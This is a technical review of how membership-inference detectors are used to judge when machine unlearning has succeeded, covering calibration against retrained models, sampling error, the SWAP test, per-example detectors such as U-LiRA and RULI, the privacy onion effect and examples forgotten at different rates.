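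The audits by Sarmasarkar and colleagues show the same asymmetry in practice. In each run, they chose at random which candidate examples the model would train on and then unlearn, and a detector had to guess the choice from the finished model. They converted the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence. On CIFAR-100, with a randomly chosen forget set, the bound was 79.5 for a short burst of gradient ascent followed by training on the retain set, 81.5 for training on the retain set alone, and 142.5 for a method that uses the curvature of the loss. This last method has a mathematical guarantee, but the proof assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks don't have. All three bounds clearly rule out meaningful protection, since even an $\varepsilon$ of 3 offers hardly any.

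The low readings are much harder to interpret. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited a method that adds noise during unlearning and whose guarantee holds for neural networks. They set the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ as high as 100,000, which is meaningless as a guarantee in practice, and the audit still returned a value of about zero. Either the method forgets far better than its guarantee requires or the detector is too weak to show that it doesn't, and they leave the question open. They then tried two simpler problems with convex losses, where the mathematics is easier to follow. For a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 5, their better audit established values of 0.29 and 1.45, which are closer to the guarantee but still well below it.

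Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, give a different reason not to conclude from a detector's failure that the model has forgotten. Many detectors learn to separate examples the model trained on from examples it never saw, but developers then apply them to forgotten examples, which are a third kind. Unlearning may move a forgotten photograph to a region of the model's internal features where neither of the other kinds is normally found. If that region is on the "unseen" side of the detector's boundary, the detector classifies the photograph as unseen even though it doesn't resemble an unseen one.

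Sun and colleagues call this bias unavoidable, which seems too strong. Their theorem adds a term for the mismatch to an upper limit on the detector's error, so the error could be larger but need not be. The objection also doesn't apply to detectors that learn directly from forgotten examples, as the basic attack of Kurmanji and colleagues does. The replacement that Sun and colleagues propose estimates what share of the forget set looks like unseen data, by treating the set's features as a blend of those of seen and unseen examples. An example that resembles neither would presumably distort that estimate too.

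### When the retrained model is not at 0.5

Even with an ideal detector, 0.5 is the right target only if a retrained model would also score 0.5. In the experiment by Di and colleagues where the two groups came from different classes, the attack scored 99% on the retrained model. A gap that large is obvious, but smaller mismatches are more dangerous because they look like incomplete unlearning.

Take the contributor whose stable photographs are unusually clear. Suppose that a retrained model would give them an average loss of 1.4 and the held-out horses an average of 1.58, and that the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUC of a loss-based detector is then

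$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.58 - \text{average forget loss}}{0.5\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the retrained model this comes to 0.60. If the held-out losses stay where they are during unlearning, the run looks like this:

| Average loss on the forget set | AUC | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.83 | Early in the run |
| 1.20 | 0.70 | Still under-unlearned |
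| 1.40 | 0.60 | Matches the retrained model on average |
| 1.58 | 0.50 | Where the rule stops |
| 1.80 | 0.38 | Further past the target |

A rule that aims for 0.50 passes the right checkpoint and stops when the average loss is 0.18 too high. Anyone with a retrained model could compare the two models' losses on the contributor's photographs and tell the models apart with an AUC of 0.60. By removing a harmless difference between two sets of photographs, the developer has made the unlearned model differ from the retrained one. If the forgotten photographs were harder than the held-out ones, the retrained model might score 0.40, and a rule that stopped at 0.50 would stop too early and leave some of the photographs' influence in place.

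The corrected rule replaces 0.5 with the retrained model's own score:

$$t^* = \arg\min_t \left| \text{AUC}_t - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}} \right|.$$

PrivLeak, a score for language models, includes this correction, but it requires the retrained model. A check that takes less compute is to run both groups through a model that trained on neither, such as a small one trained on part of the retain set. If a detector can separate the groups using that model, the pictures themselves differ. The detector's AUC on the small model may not equal its AUC on the large one, so the check is better for detecting a mismatch than for setting an exact target.

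Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing the forget set at random. Hayes and colleagues drew 200 forgotten and 200 unseen pictures from the same class of CIFAR-10, so neither group should be systematically easier. But the data in a real deletion request isn't a random sample of the training data, so a rule that works well in such experiments can be miscalibrated for a real request.

Even the corrected rule matches the two models only on average, so *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) recommends comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one on each forgotten example.

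### Small samples and repeated checks

An AUC from a limited number of examples is only an estimate. With $n$ forgotten and $m$ held-out examples, its standard error when the true value is near 0.5 is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n + m + 1}{12\,nm}}.$$

With 200 examples in each group, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.029, so a detector that can't tell the groups apart will usually have an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56. With 25 in each group, the standard error is 0.08 and the range widens to roughly 0.34 to 0.66. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 1,700 examples per group.

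Even with unlimited held-out photographs, the standard error for 25 forgotten ones is 0.058, because 25 photographs can easily be a little clearer or stranger than average. The same photographs would be easy or hard for a retrained model, so comparing against its score would remove much of this error. For a small forget set, then, part of the sampling error comes from the calibration problem.

Repeated checks make matters worse for a developer who stops at the first good reading. Suppose that unlearning has stalled and the detector's true AUC is 0.56 at every checkpoint. If the readings were independent, the chances of being misled would be roughly these:

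| Examples per group | One reading at or below 0.50 | At least one of 20 readings at or below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 32% |
| 100 | 7% | 77% |
| 25 | 23% | Over 99% |

Errors in real readings tend to be correlated, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar models and the developer usually tests them on the same examples. This lowers the chance that a reading dips by luck, which would be between 2% and 32% for 200 examples per group. But averaging over many checkpoints won't cancel the error they share. If the held-out pictures happen to be easy, for example, every reading is off in the same direction.

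The detector reading used to choose a checkpoint is a biased measure of that checkpoint's quality, so the final check needs fresh examples. Forgotten examples are scarce because they must come from the forget set. A developer with 200 of them could use 100 to choose the checkpoint and 100 to audit it, comparing each group with 100 held-out examples. If the audit reading were exactly 0.50, the true value could still plausibly be as high as about 0.57. Reporting that limit is more informative than reporting that the detector was "at chance". If the audit fails and the developer chooses another checkpoint, the audit examples have influenced that choice and are no longer fresh.

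Other kinds of audit face the same constraints. The method of Sarmasarkar and colleagues is valid only if the detector is built and tested on separate runs. They also tried an older style of audit for comparison and found that with ten test runs, the confidence intervals were so wide that even a detector that made no mistakes could not establish any $\varepsilon$ above zero. Sun and colleagues resample the forget set many times, repeat their estimate on each sample, and report the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This takes little compute and shows how much the estimate depends on which examples were in the forget set, but it doesn't reveal a poorly matched held-out set.

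### A game in which retraining always scores perfectly

In *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) try to solve the calibration problem by changing the score. They borrow a method from cryptography, where researchers measure security by how often an attacker would win a carefully defined game. The paper first appeared as a 2024 preprint titled *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*.

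The game begins with a random split of the data into a retain set, a forget set and a held-out set, the last two of equal size. The unlearner trains a model on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. An auditor receives the finished model and a supply of examples that all come from the forget set or all from the held-out set, and has to guess which. The auditor's *advantage* is

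$$\text{Adv} = \left|\ \underset{\text{splits}}{\text{average}}\Big[\Pr(\text{guess "forgotten"} \mid \text{forget set}) - \Pr(\text{guess "forgotten"} \mid \text{held-out set})\Big]\right|,$$

where the average runs over every possible split. A method's *Unlearning Quality* is 1 minus the advantage of the best auditor.

Retraining gets a perfect score because every split can be paired with one in which the forget and held-out sets are swapped. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, which is the same in both splits, so the auditor faces the same model each time. If the auditor tends to call clear photographs "forgotten", this helps it when those photographs are in the forget set and hurts it equally when they are in the held-out set. Any other bias cancels across the two splits in the same way.

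There are far too many splits to try them all, so Tu and colleagues propose the *SWAP test*, which uses one split and then the same split with the forget and held-out sets swapped. Retraining still scores perfectly. Two random splits would not work, because an auditor could memorise which examples are in the forget set both times and which are held out both times, and succeed without looking at the model.

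They illustrate the test with six data points, A to F. On the retrained model, an imperfect detector calls A, E and F "forgotten". One unlearning method leaves faint traces, which raise the detector's estimated probability by 0.1 for each forgotten point, and a worse method raises it by 0.2. The detector guesses "forgotten" from 0.5 upwards. Its advantage, with the sign kept for each split, is:

| Model | A, B, C forgotten | D, E, F forgotten | SWAP result |
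|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Faint traces | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Stronger traces | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When the forget set is A, B and C, choosing the model whose score is closest to chance level means choosing the one with faint traces over the retrained one. When the forget set is D, E and F, all three models score the same, so the obvious correction, subtracting the retrained model's score, can't separate them either. Only the SWAP result ranks the models correctly.

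Part of the problem in the second split comes from the fixed cutoff, because none of the changes there moves a point across 0.5. The AUCs for the same split would be 0.56, 0.61 and 0.72, which rank the models correctly. Tu and colleagues' example is therefore a better argument against correcting accuracy this way than against correcting AUC.

### How the game works in practice

Finding the best possible auditor is impossible, so Tu and colleagues use the strongest of several existing attacks. These attacks classify one example at a time, although an auditor in the game may pool evidence from many. Tu and colleagues note that pooling could be realistic, since pictures from one web page are likely to be either all in the training data or all absent. Pooling can also make an auditor much more accurate. Suppose a detector is right 53% of the time on single photographs. If it is given 100 photographs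 that are either all forgotten or all unseen, and its errors are independent, taking the majority of its guesses would give the right answer about 73% of the time. A detector near chance on single examples can therefore still be useful on a whole collection.

In their main experiment, the task was to make image classifiers forget a tenth of their CIFAR-10 training data. The methods included Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, SalUn, which changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set, and SSD, which shrinks such weights. The table compares the quality score (higher is better) with an ordinary AUC (closer to 0.5 is better):

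| Method | Unlearning Quality | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Fine-tuning the final layer | 0.574 | 0.753 |
| Retraining the final layer | 0.576 | 0.752 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.628 | 0.701 |
| SalUn | 0.689 | 0.732 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 | 0.675 |
| SSD | 0.888 | 0.756 |
| Full retraining | 0.993 | 0.512 |

Full retraining scores well on both measures, but SSD has the best quality score of the approximate methods and the worst AUC. Tu and colleagues count SSD's high quality score in favour of their measure, because SSD was the newest method they tested. But the attacks behind that score probably failed to detect a signal, perhaps because they used poorly placed cutoffs. SSD's quality score of 0.888 means that the best attack had an advantage of 0.112. If no cutoff gave a larger advantage, the AUC could not exceed about 0.61, yet it was 0.756. Bias in the split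 is unlikely to explain the gap, since the retrained model's AUC was close to chance.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that weak attacks are a limitation. A model that had unlearned nothing still got 0.587 out of 1, which they attribute partly to the attacks. The quality score is thus subject to the same asymmetry as any detector. A low score is evidence of failure, while a high one may only mean that nobody has tried a better attack. (A useless model that answers at random would also get full marks, a problem that Georgiev and colleagues raise about a similar test.)

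The theory comes with a guarantee of its own. Tu and colleagues prove that for any $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning method,

$$\text{Adv} \le 2\left(1 - \frac{2 - 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}\right).$$

The factor of 2 arises because the proof compares the unlearned model with the retrained one twice, once on forgotten examples and once on held-out ones. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.1, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the limit rules nothing out. The main check used models trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon$ values of 50, 150 and 600. The scores fell as $\varepsilon$ rose, as expected, but no result could have broken the limit. A smaller experiment on telling handwritten 3s from 8s used $\varepsilon$ values from 0.8 down to 0.3. The measured advantage fell from 0.010 to 0.003, while the theorem's limits were 0.76 and 0.30.

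They also argue that their score ranks methods more consistently than AUC does. In their example, AUC ranks gradient ascent above Fisher forgetting when $\varepsilon$ is 50 or 600 but below it when $\varepsilon$ is 150. But the AUCs differ by at most 0.003, and the standard errors could be as large as 0.01, so the changes in ranking may be noise.

The computation required is a more serious obstacle for someone deciding when to stop. The SWAP test needs a second original model, trained on the held-out set in place of the forget set, and training it takes about as much computation as the retraining that the developer wanted to avoid. The result also averages over forgetting both sets, so it doesn't measure how well the model forgot the contributor's photographs alone. Tu and colleagues suggest running the test on a small scale to choose an unlearning method. Their rankings stayed mostly the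 same as the amount of data changed, but the scores changed a lot. Gradient ascent scored 0.124 with a tenth of the data and 0.656 with all of it, so a small trial might identify a good method without showing how many steps to run it for on the full model.

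## Weak detectors that signal success too early

A weak detector's accuracy can fall to chance while the examples meant to be forgotten are still identifiable. This happens easily when the detector applies the same rule to every example, because examples differ so much from one another.

### One rule for every example

A *population detector* uses a single decision rule for all examples. The loss-threshold attack is one, since it applies the same cutoff to every photograph. So is the basic attack of Kurmanji and colleagues. Even an attack built on shadow models (also called *reference models*), like the one by Tsiolakis and colleagues, is a population detector if it pools all the examples to learn one rule.

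Suppose the forget set consists of two photographs of horses, one clear and one that shows only the ears. The losses are invented:

| Photograph | Loss if the model never saw it | Loss after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ears only | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Suppose unlearning leaves a clear photograph of a horse with a loss of 0.5 and a photograph of a horse's ears with a loss of 1.5, when their losses should be about 0.2 and 3.0. The first loss is too high and the second is too low, but neither looks unusual because unseen horse photographs have losses anywhere between 0.2 and 3. If the held-out set also has one clear photograph and one of ears, with losses of 0.2 and 3.0, each forgotten photograph has a higher loss than one of them and a lower loss than the other. The AUC is then exactly 0.5, and a rule that aims for chance level would stop here. To detect the problem, an auditor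 has to know what loss each photograph ought to have.

### How U-LiRA works

A *per-example detector* has a separate decision rule for each example. Hayes and colleagues built theirs, U-LiRA, by adapting LiRA, the attack that Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in 2021. For the photograph of the ears, it works like this:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of data that include the photograph, then make each of them unlearn it with the algorithm under test.
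2. Train many other reference models on samples that don't include it.
3. Run the photograph through all of these models and record the probability $p$ that each one gives to "horse".
4. Convert each probability to a logit, $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, and the logit spreads them out into something closer to a bell curve.
5. Fit one Gaussian (bell curve) to the logits from the models that unlearned the photograph, with mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, and another to those from the models that never saw it, with $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$.
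6. Compute the logit $o$ that the model under test gives the photograph, and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

The comparison in the last step is the *likelihood ratio*,

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\,\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the Gaussian. If the two cases were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the model unlearned the photograph is $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$, and U-LiRA labels the photograph "forgotten" when this exceeds one half.

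In the invented example, the losses of 1.5 and 3.0 correspond to logits of about −1.25 and −2.95. Suppose these are the means of the two curves, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the model under test gives "horse" a probability of 20%, its logit is −1.39, $\Lambda$ is about 29, and the probability that it unlearned the photograph is 97%. Over many models, this test would be right about 92% of the time on the ears and, with the same spread, about 81% of the time on the clear photograph. A single loss threshold applied to the same outputs does little better than guessing.

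Perfect unlearning would make the two curves coincide for every photograph, so $\Lambda$ would always be 1. If the fitted curves are accurate, no other test of the same measurement catches more forgotten examples than the ratio test does at the same rate of false alarms. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

To compare the two kinds of detector, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's training pictures, so about 128 models trained on each picture. Each model then unlearned 40 different forget sets, one at a time, each containing 200 pictures from a single class. Half of the resulting 10,240 unlearned models served as reference models and half as targets. After discarding runs where unlearning had plainly failed, the researchers had, for any given picture, 128 reference models that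 had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

Their population detector was the basic attack of Kurmanji and colleagues, which did best among the population detectors they tried. It had the advantage of learning from labelled outputs of the model under test, whereas U-LiRA learned only from other models.

Before any unlearning, both detectors were right more than 78% of the time. After the two most successful methods, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse (which trains further on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero), the population detector's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population detector's. For example, if the population detector scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. So unlearning had removed a good deal of the evidence, but much less than the population detector's accuracy implied. The two detectors also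 disagreed widely on PaLM 2, a Google language model.

These accuracies are averages over 5,120 target models. A developer has one model, and on a test of 100 forgotten and 100 held-out pictures, an accuracy of 54% is well within the noise around 50%. The developer would probably stop unlearning at that point and report success.

The two detectors ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a population detector may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though it can't show that any of them has finished unlearning. Choosing a stopping point is a different problem, because it requires ranking checkpoints from a single run, whereas Hayes and colleagues compared methods they had already tuned. In the example of the two horses, the population detector would rank the flawed checkpoint above a slightly better one with an AUC of 0.52.

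### When the curves have the wrong shape

U-LiRA's accuracy can also fall to chance too early, because it summarises each group of reference models by a mean and a standard deviation. Suppose that unlearning is erratic, and half of the reference models end up with a high logit for a photograph and half with a low one. If their mean and standard deviation match those of the models that were never trained on the photograph, the two fitted Gaussians will be almost identical. U-LiRA will then be unable to tell the two groups apart, even though their logits are distributed very differently.

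Hayes and colleagues constructed such a case, and U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time. Accuracy rose to nearly 80% when they replaced the Gaussians with a *kernel density estimate*, which puts a small bump at each recorded value and adds up the bumps, so the curve can take any shape. For a real CIFAR-10 picture whose logits were skewed with a long tail, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. A per-example detector can therefore be at chance on an example that a slightly different version could still pick out. This one picture was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the Gaussian fit fails.

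A kernel density estimate needs more reference models than a Gaussian to produce a smooth, reliable curve, so it isn't always better. With few reference models, a roughly correct Gaussian may beat a flexible curve that fits noise in the data. Hayes and colleagues also point out that anyone can give a model's outputs this two-humped shape without retraining it, so a dishonest developer could pass a Gaussian audit without making the model forget anything.

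### Testing the most exposed examples

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, builds on U-LiRA with a detector called RULI. It uses kernel density estimates throughout and changes the reference models. In U-LiRA's published algorithm, the models that never saw an example are freshly trained and haven't unlearned anything. But unlearning can shift a model's outputs on every picture, including pictures it never saw. An unseen picture in an unlearned model may therefore match neither curve well. RULI compares like with like by using reference models that never saw the picture but did unlearn other examples. (The criticism applies less to the CIFAR-10 experiment by Hayes and colleagues, who seem to have drawn both groups from models that had gone through unlearning.)

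RULI's other change is in the choice of examples. Most evaluations forget a random sample, and most pictures in a random sample are hard to identify even before unlearning. The researchers used LiRA to find 600 *vulnerable* pictures, which the original attack could identify confidently, and 600 *protected* ones, which it could not. They put pictures of both kinds in the forget set and tested the detector only on the vulnerable ones. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs, with the researchers' own reimplementation of U-LiRA:

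| Method | Pictures tested | U-LiRA | RULI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Random, from one class | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| SCRUB | Vulnerable | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| ℓ1-sparse | Random, from one class | 50.2% | 51.7% |
| ℓ1-sparse | Vulnerable | 55.7% | 54.4% |

The choice of pictures mattered much more than the choice of detector. RULI was better than U-LiRA in two of the four rows and worse in the other two, but both detectors did better on vulnerable pictures in all four. Any stopping rule that relies on an average could therefore miss pictures that are still exposed. If one forgotten picture in twenty were as exposed as SCRUB's vulnerable pictures and the detector could only guess on the rest, its overall accuracy would be 50.8%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

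Mixing vulnerable and protected pictures also made the vulnerable ones harder to forget. In a single run of SCRUB, RULI's AUC on vulnerable pictures was 0.57 when the forget set contained only those, but 0.74 when it also contained protected pictures. The researchers suspect this happens because each unlearning step follows the average gradient of a batch, so the protected pictures dilute the contribution of the vulnerable ones. They leave confirming this to later work.

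The clearest false signal comes from a vision transformer (a different type of image model from ResNet-18) on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class image dataset. SCRUB had to make the model forget randomly chosen pictures. A population detector had an AUC of 0.496, almost exactly chance (0.5), but RULI's AUC on the same task was 0.597. With 250 forgotten and 250 held-out pictures, the standard error of an AUC near chance is about 0.026, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain RULI's result.

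RULI also separately tests whether the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one. This test compares the unlearned model's output on a forgotten picture with the output on an unseen picture from a model that has unlearned nothing. For ℓ1-sparse, with vulnerable and protected pictures in the forget set, this test was right 81% of the time, while the test for leaked membership was right only 54% of the time. A model can thus leak little about which pictures it was trained on and still behave quite differently from a retrained one. However, the first test also picks up any general change that unlearning made to the model, such as the effect of removing weights, so the 81% is not direct evidence that traces of the forgotten pictures remain.

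### A stronger attack is not stronger everywhere

More recent work often reports two detectors side by side. Mirlach and colleagues scored the same models with a simple attack based on the loss and with a version of RMIA, a membership-inference attack that adjusts for how hard each picture is. Their version divides the model's probability for the correct label by the average probability from four reference models that never trained on the forget set. A confident answer then counts as evidence of membership only if models that never saw the picture are less confident. These are average AUCs over three runs, for a transformer trained on Tiny-ImageNet that had to forget a random tenth of its data:

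| Model | Simple attack | RMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.947 | 0.864 |
| Further training on the retain set | 0.569 | 0.624 |
| SalUn | 0.522 | 0.558 |
| AMUN | 0.519 | 0.554 |
| ReGUn | 0.455 | 0.499 |
| Retrained | 0.504 | 0.503 |

AMUN uses deliberately altered images to encourage forgetting, while ReGUn, proposed by Mirlach and colleagues, trains the model to treat forgotten images like held-out ones. For SalUn and AMUN, the simple attack performs close to chance, but RMIA still finds a clear difference. On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller but in the same direction, with AMUN scoring 0.498 under the simple attack and 0.526 under RMIA.

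The other rows show the risk of relying on RMIA alone. The simple attack does better on the original model, which had memorised its training data so thoroughly that a low loss was nearly enough to identify a member. Dividing by the reference models' confidence probably discarded some useful information. ReGUn is the more important exception. RMIA's AUC on it is almost exactly at chance, but the simple attack's is 0.455, which becomes 0.545 if an auditor reverses the ranking. A developer who used only RMIA would have missed this. It makes sense to run several detectors and judge the model by whichever result is furthest from what a retrained model would give.

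Sun and colleagues found a larger disagreement between detectors. They retrained a vision transformer without a tenth of its CINIC-10 training data (CINIC-10 is a larger relative of CIFAR-10), then measured what share of the removed pictures each detector classified as unseen. A perfect detector would score 100%. With 16 reference models each, RULI scored 90%, LiRA 84% and RMIA 15%. Much of RMIA's error may come from a badly placed cutoff, which wouldn't affect an AUC, but a developer who waited for RMIA to classify the pictures as unseen would never stop unlearning.

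### The privacy onion effect

Even a correct membership inference result may not stay correct, because an example's exposure depends on the rest of the training data. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used LiRA to find the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that were easiest to identify as members. They then trained new models on the other 45,000 and ran LiRA again.

The attack originally identified 1.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If removing the exposed pictures had no effect on the others, that figure should have dropped to 0.1%, but it dropped only to 0.6%. Removing the outermost layer of exposed pictures had exposed another layer, which gives the effect its name. Removing 5,000 random pictures made almost no difference, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause, and repeated measurements agreed too closely for noise to explain the result.

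The effect was local. For one picture, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. Ten pictures were also chosen because they seemed safe, with attack accuracies of about 51%. Removing the 25 most influential pictures for each raised the average accuracy to 57%. The rise is modest, but an audit would have passed these pictures before the removal.

A near-duplicate can make forgetting look complete by masking a trace of the deleted example. Suppose the retain set contains a photograph almost identical to the contributor's clear one. The original model gives the contributor's photograph a loss of 0.1, and a retrained model would give it 0.2 because it learned from the duplicate. No detector can find much of a difference, so the developer does very little unlearning, which is reasonable at the time. Later, the owner of the duplicate asks for deletion too.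 A model retrained without either photograph would give the contributor's a loss of 1.4, but the deployed model may still give it 0.2.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that auditors should repeat their tests whenever the training data changes. For unlearning, this means keeping earlier forget sets in the audit after each new batch of deletions. That is awkward, since somebody has to store data that people asked the company to erase. (The experiments themselves removed data by retraining and measured pictures that stayed in, so they don't show how often this happens to forgotten examples.)

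There is some evidence that deletion exposes retained data more generally. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, ran a population detector on a CIFAR-10 model before and after retraining it without a forget set. The share of retained pictures correctly labelled as members rose from 80% to 91%, and it also rose on three other datasets. These figures don't establish how much privacy the retained pictures lost, because they count only members, and a detector that had become more likely to label any picture a member would produce the same increase.

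### What a strong detector costs

Nearly all the computation for a per-example detector goes into training the reference models. In a test on CIFAR-100 by Sun and colleagues, LiRA took 1.5 seconds once its eight reference models were ready, but training each model took 41 minutes. A reference model generally takes as long to train as the model under audit, so training all eight takes as much computation as eight retraining runs. For an audit of 1,200 examples, *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* puts the computation for U-LiRA at about 270 times that of training one reference model. RULI needs only about 36 times that amount, because it uses each reference model for many examples in different roles.

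The RMIA test by Mirlach and colleagues looks the most clearly self-defeating, because it trains its four reference models on the retain set. A company that had even one of these models could deploy it and skip unlearning.

The comparison is fairer if the reference models serve many deletion requests. When each model is trained on a random half of the data, as in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, every example is in about half of the models, so the same set can be used for any deletion request. Each request then requires new unlearning runs on the reference models but no new training. To use U-LiRA for stopping, the developer would also have to save the reference models' outputs at every checkpoint, because outputs after three epochs of unlearning are a poor guide to outputs after ten. Hayes and colleagues tried building such reference values into the unlearning process, with limited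 success. The onion effect limits reuse, since the reference models gradually stop matching the data as deletions accumulate.

Sun and colleagues' own method needs no reference models and takes one to four seconds, but it doesn't provide a natural stopping point either. On one CIFAR-100 model, the more accurate of its two versions estimated that 76% of the forget set looked unseen after SCRUB, and 90% after full retraining. The developer would need a retrained model to find out that the target was 90% and not 100%.

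A developer can save compute by training reference models only for a small version of the task and using them to measure how much the population detector misses. If U-LiRA still scores 60% when the population detector reaches 50%, the developer knows not to accept 50% from the population detector as proof of unlearning on the full model. It also helps to run a separate test on the examples where unlearning is most likely to fail. Carlini and colleagues found that the pictures most exposed to membership inference were generally unusual and sometimes mislabelled, so a developer can find some of these examples by looking through the forget set, without training anything.

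## Examples that are forgotten at different rates

Even with a perfect per-example detector, a developer has to choose one checkpoint for the whole forget set. If some examples reach their target values long before others, no checkpoint is right for all of them. A detector that averages over the set can miss this completely.

### Two halves that cancel out

Suppose the losses on unseen photographs follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a retrained model's losses on the forgotten photographs would follow the same curve. Both halves of the forget set start with an average loss of zero. Unlearning raises that average by 0.3 per epoch in one half and by 0.1 in the other, while the standard deviation within each half stays at 1. Real losses can't be negative, but the bell curve keeps the arithmetic simple. By the formula used earlier for the unusually clear stable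 photographs, a half with average loss $m$ has an AUC of $\Phi\big((2-m)/\sqrt{2}\big)$. The AUC for the whole forget set is the average of the two halves' AUCs.

| Epoch | Average loss, slow half | Average loss, fast half | AUC, slow half | AUC, fast half | AUC, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
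| 15 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

A rule that stops unlearning when membership inference accuracy reaches chance level stops at epoch 10. The half of the examples that is forgotten faster passed its target around epoch 7, and the slower half won't reach its target until epoch 20. The rule stops at epoch 10 because the two halves' errors are equal and opposite there, so they cancel exactly when the halves are measured together.

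At epoch 10, an auditor who knew which of the two halves a photograph came from could be right 69% of the time. An auditor without that knowledge could still be right 60% of the time by using the best rule based on the loss alone.

Moving the stopping point doesn't solve the problem, because between epochs 7 and 20 each step brings the slow half closer to its target but takes the fast half further from its own.

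Gradient ascent tends to produce differences like these because it pushes harder on examples with higher losses. It initially pushes about four times as hard on a photograph with a loss of 0.5 as on one with a loss of 0.1. Similar photographs also affect one another, because a step that raises the loss on one photograph of a horse usually raises it on others.

### The missing targets problem

The developer doesn't know the target values, which differ between examples. Georgiev and colleagues call this underlying difficulty the *missing targets* problem.

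The loss on some pictures in the forget set should hardly rise, for example when the retain set has many similar pictures. The loss on some retained pictures should rise, because a retrained model would not have learned from similar pictures in the forget set. A method that raises the loss on every picture in the forget set and holds it down on every retained picture is wrong in both cases.

The problem is specific to models like neural networks. When the loss is strongly convex, only one set of weights minimises it on the retain set, so gradient descent on the retain set leads to the weights of the retrained model. A neural network can fit the retain set equally well with many sets of weights, including the original ones, so further training on the retain set barely changes its predictions on the forget set. Many methods therefore use the forget set directly to update the model.

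Georgiev and colleagues ran SCRUB, the teacher-and-student method, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. For each randomly chosen picture, they fitted a bell curve to the outputs of many retrained models. As unlearning went on, they tracked how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that curve. The likelihood is low if unlearning has gone too far or not far enough. For many of the pictures being unlearned, it rose to a high level and then fell, at different times for different pictures. Stopping before the likelihood fell for any of them would have left others not fully unlearned.

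Different kinds of data can also need very different amounts of unlearning. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers plus 300 examples to forget later: 100 strings of random characters, 100 invented private details and 100 false or hostile answers. They made the model forget one group at a time and ran U-LiRA, the per-example detector, after every epoch. With one of their two unlearning methods, the detector was least accurate on the random strings after two epochs. Its accuracy then rose quickly, and by the tenth epoch it was as high as before unlearning. For the other two groups, its accuracy fell slowly and never dropped below 80%. No single stopping point would have worked well for a developer who had to remove all three groups at once.

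The right time to stop can differ between runs, even for the same picture. Hayes and colleagues used SCRUB to make 100 models forget the same CIFAR-10 picture, varying only the order of the data. U-LiRA's estimate of the probability that a model had unlearned the picture averaged above 90%. But the estimate was below 60% for 20 of the 100 models, and U-LiRA wrongly classified ten models as never having seen the picture. Every method the researchers tested also left some forgotten pictures easier to identify, on average, than they had been before unlearning.

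### Dropping examples when they reach the target

Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each of the 100 random strings when it reached its own target. They first calculated each string's average log probability under models fine-tuned without the strings. At every unlearning step, they included only the strings whose log probability under the current model was still above that average. They ended the run once more than half of the strings no longer qualified, because beyond that point most strings would have been trivial to identify.

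Dropping strings once they reached their targets didn't work. Many kept losing probability afterwards, and at the end U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. This was an improvement over ordinary unlearning in the same setting, but still far from chance. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to give *any* random string a high loss, so continuing to unlearn the remaining strings also raised the loss on those already dropped.

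In the paper's main text, the unlearning method is gradient ascent on the forget set, but in the figure's caption it is gradient descent on the retain set. Ascent is almost certainly correct, because by the paper's definitions the descent batches contain no forgotten examples to drop.

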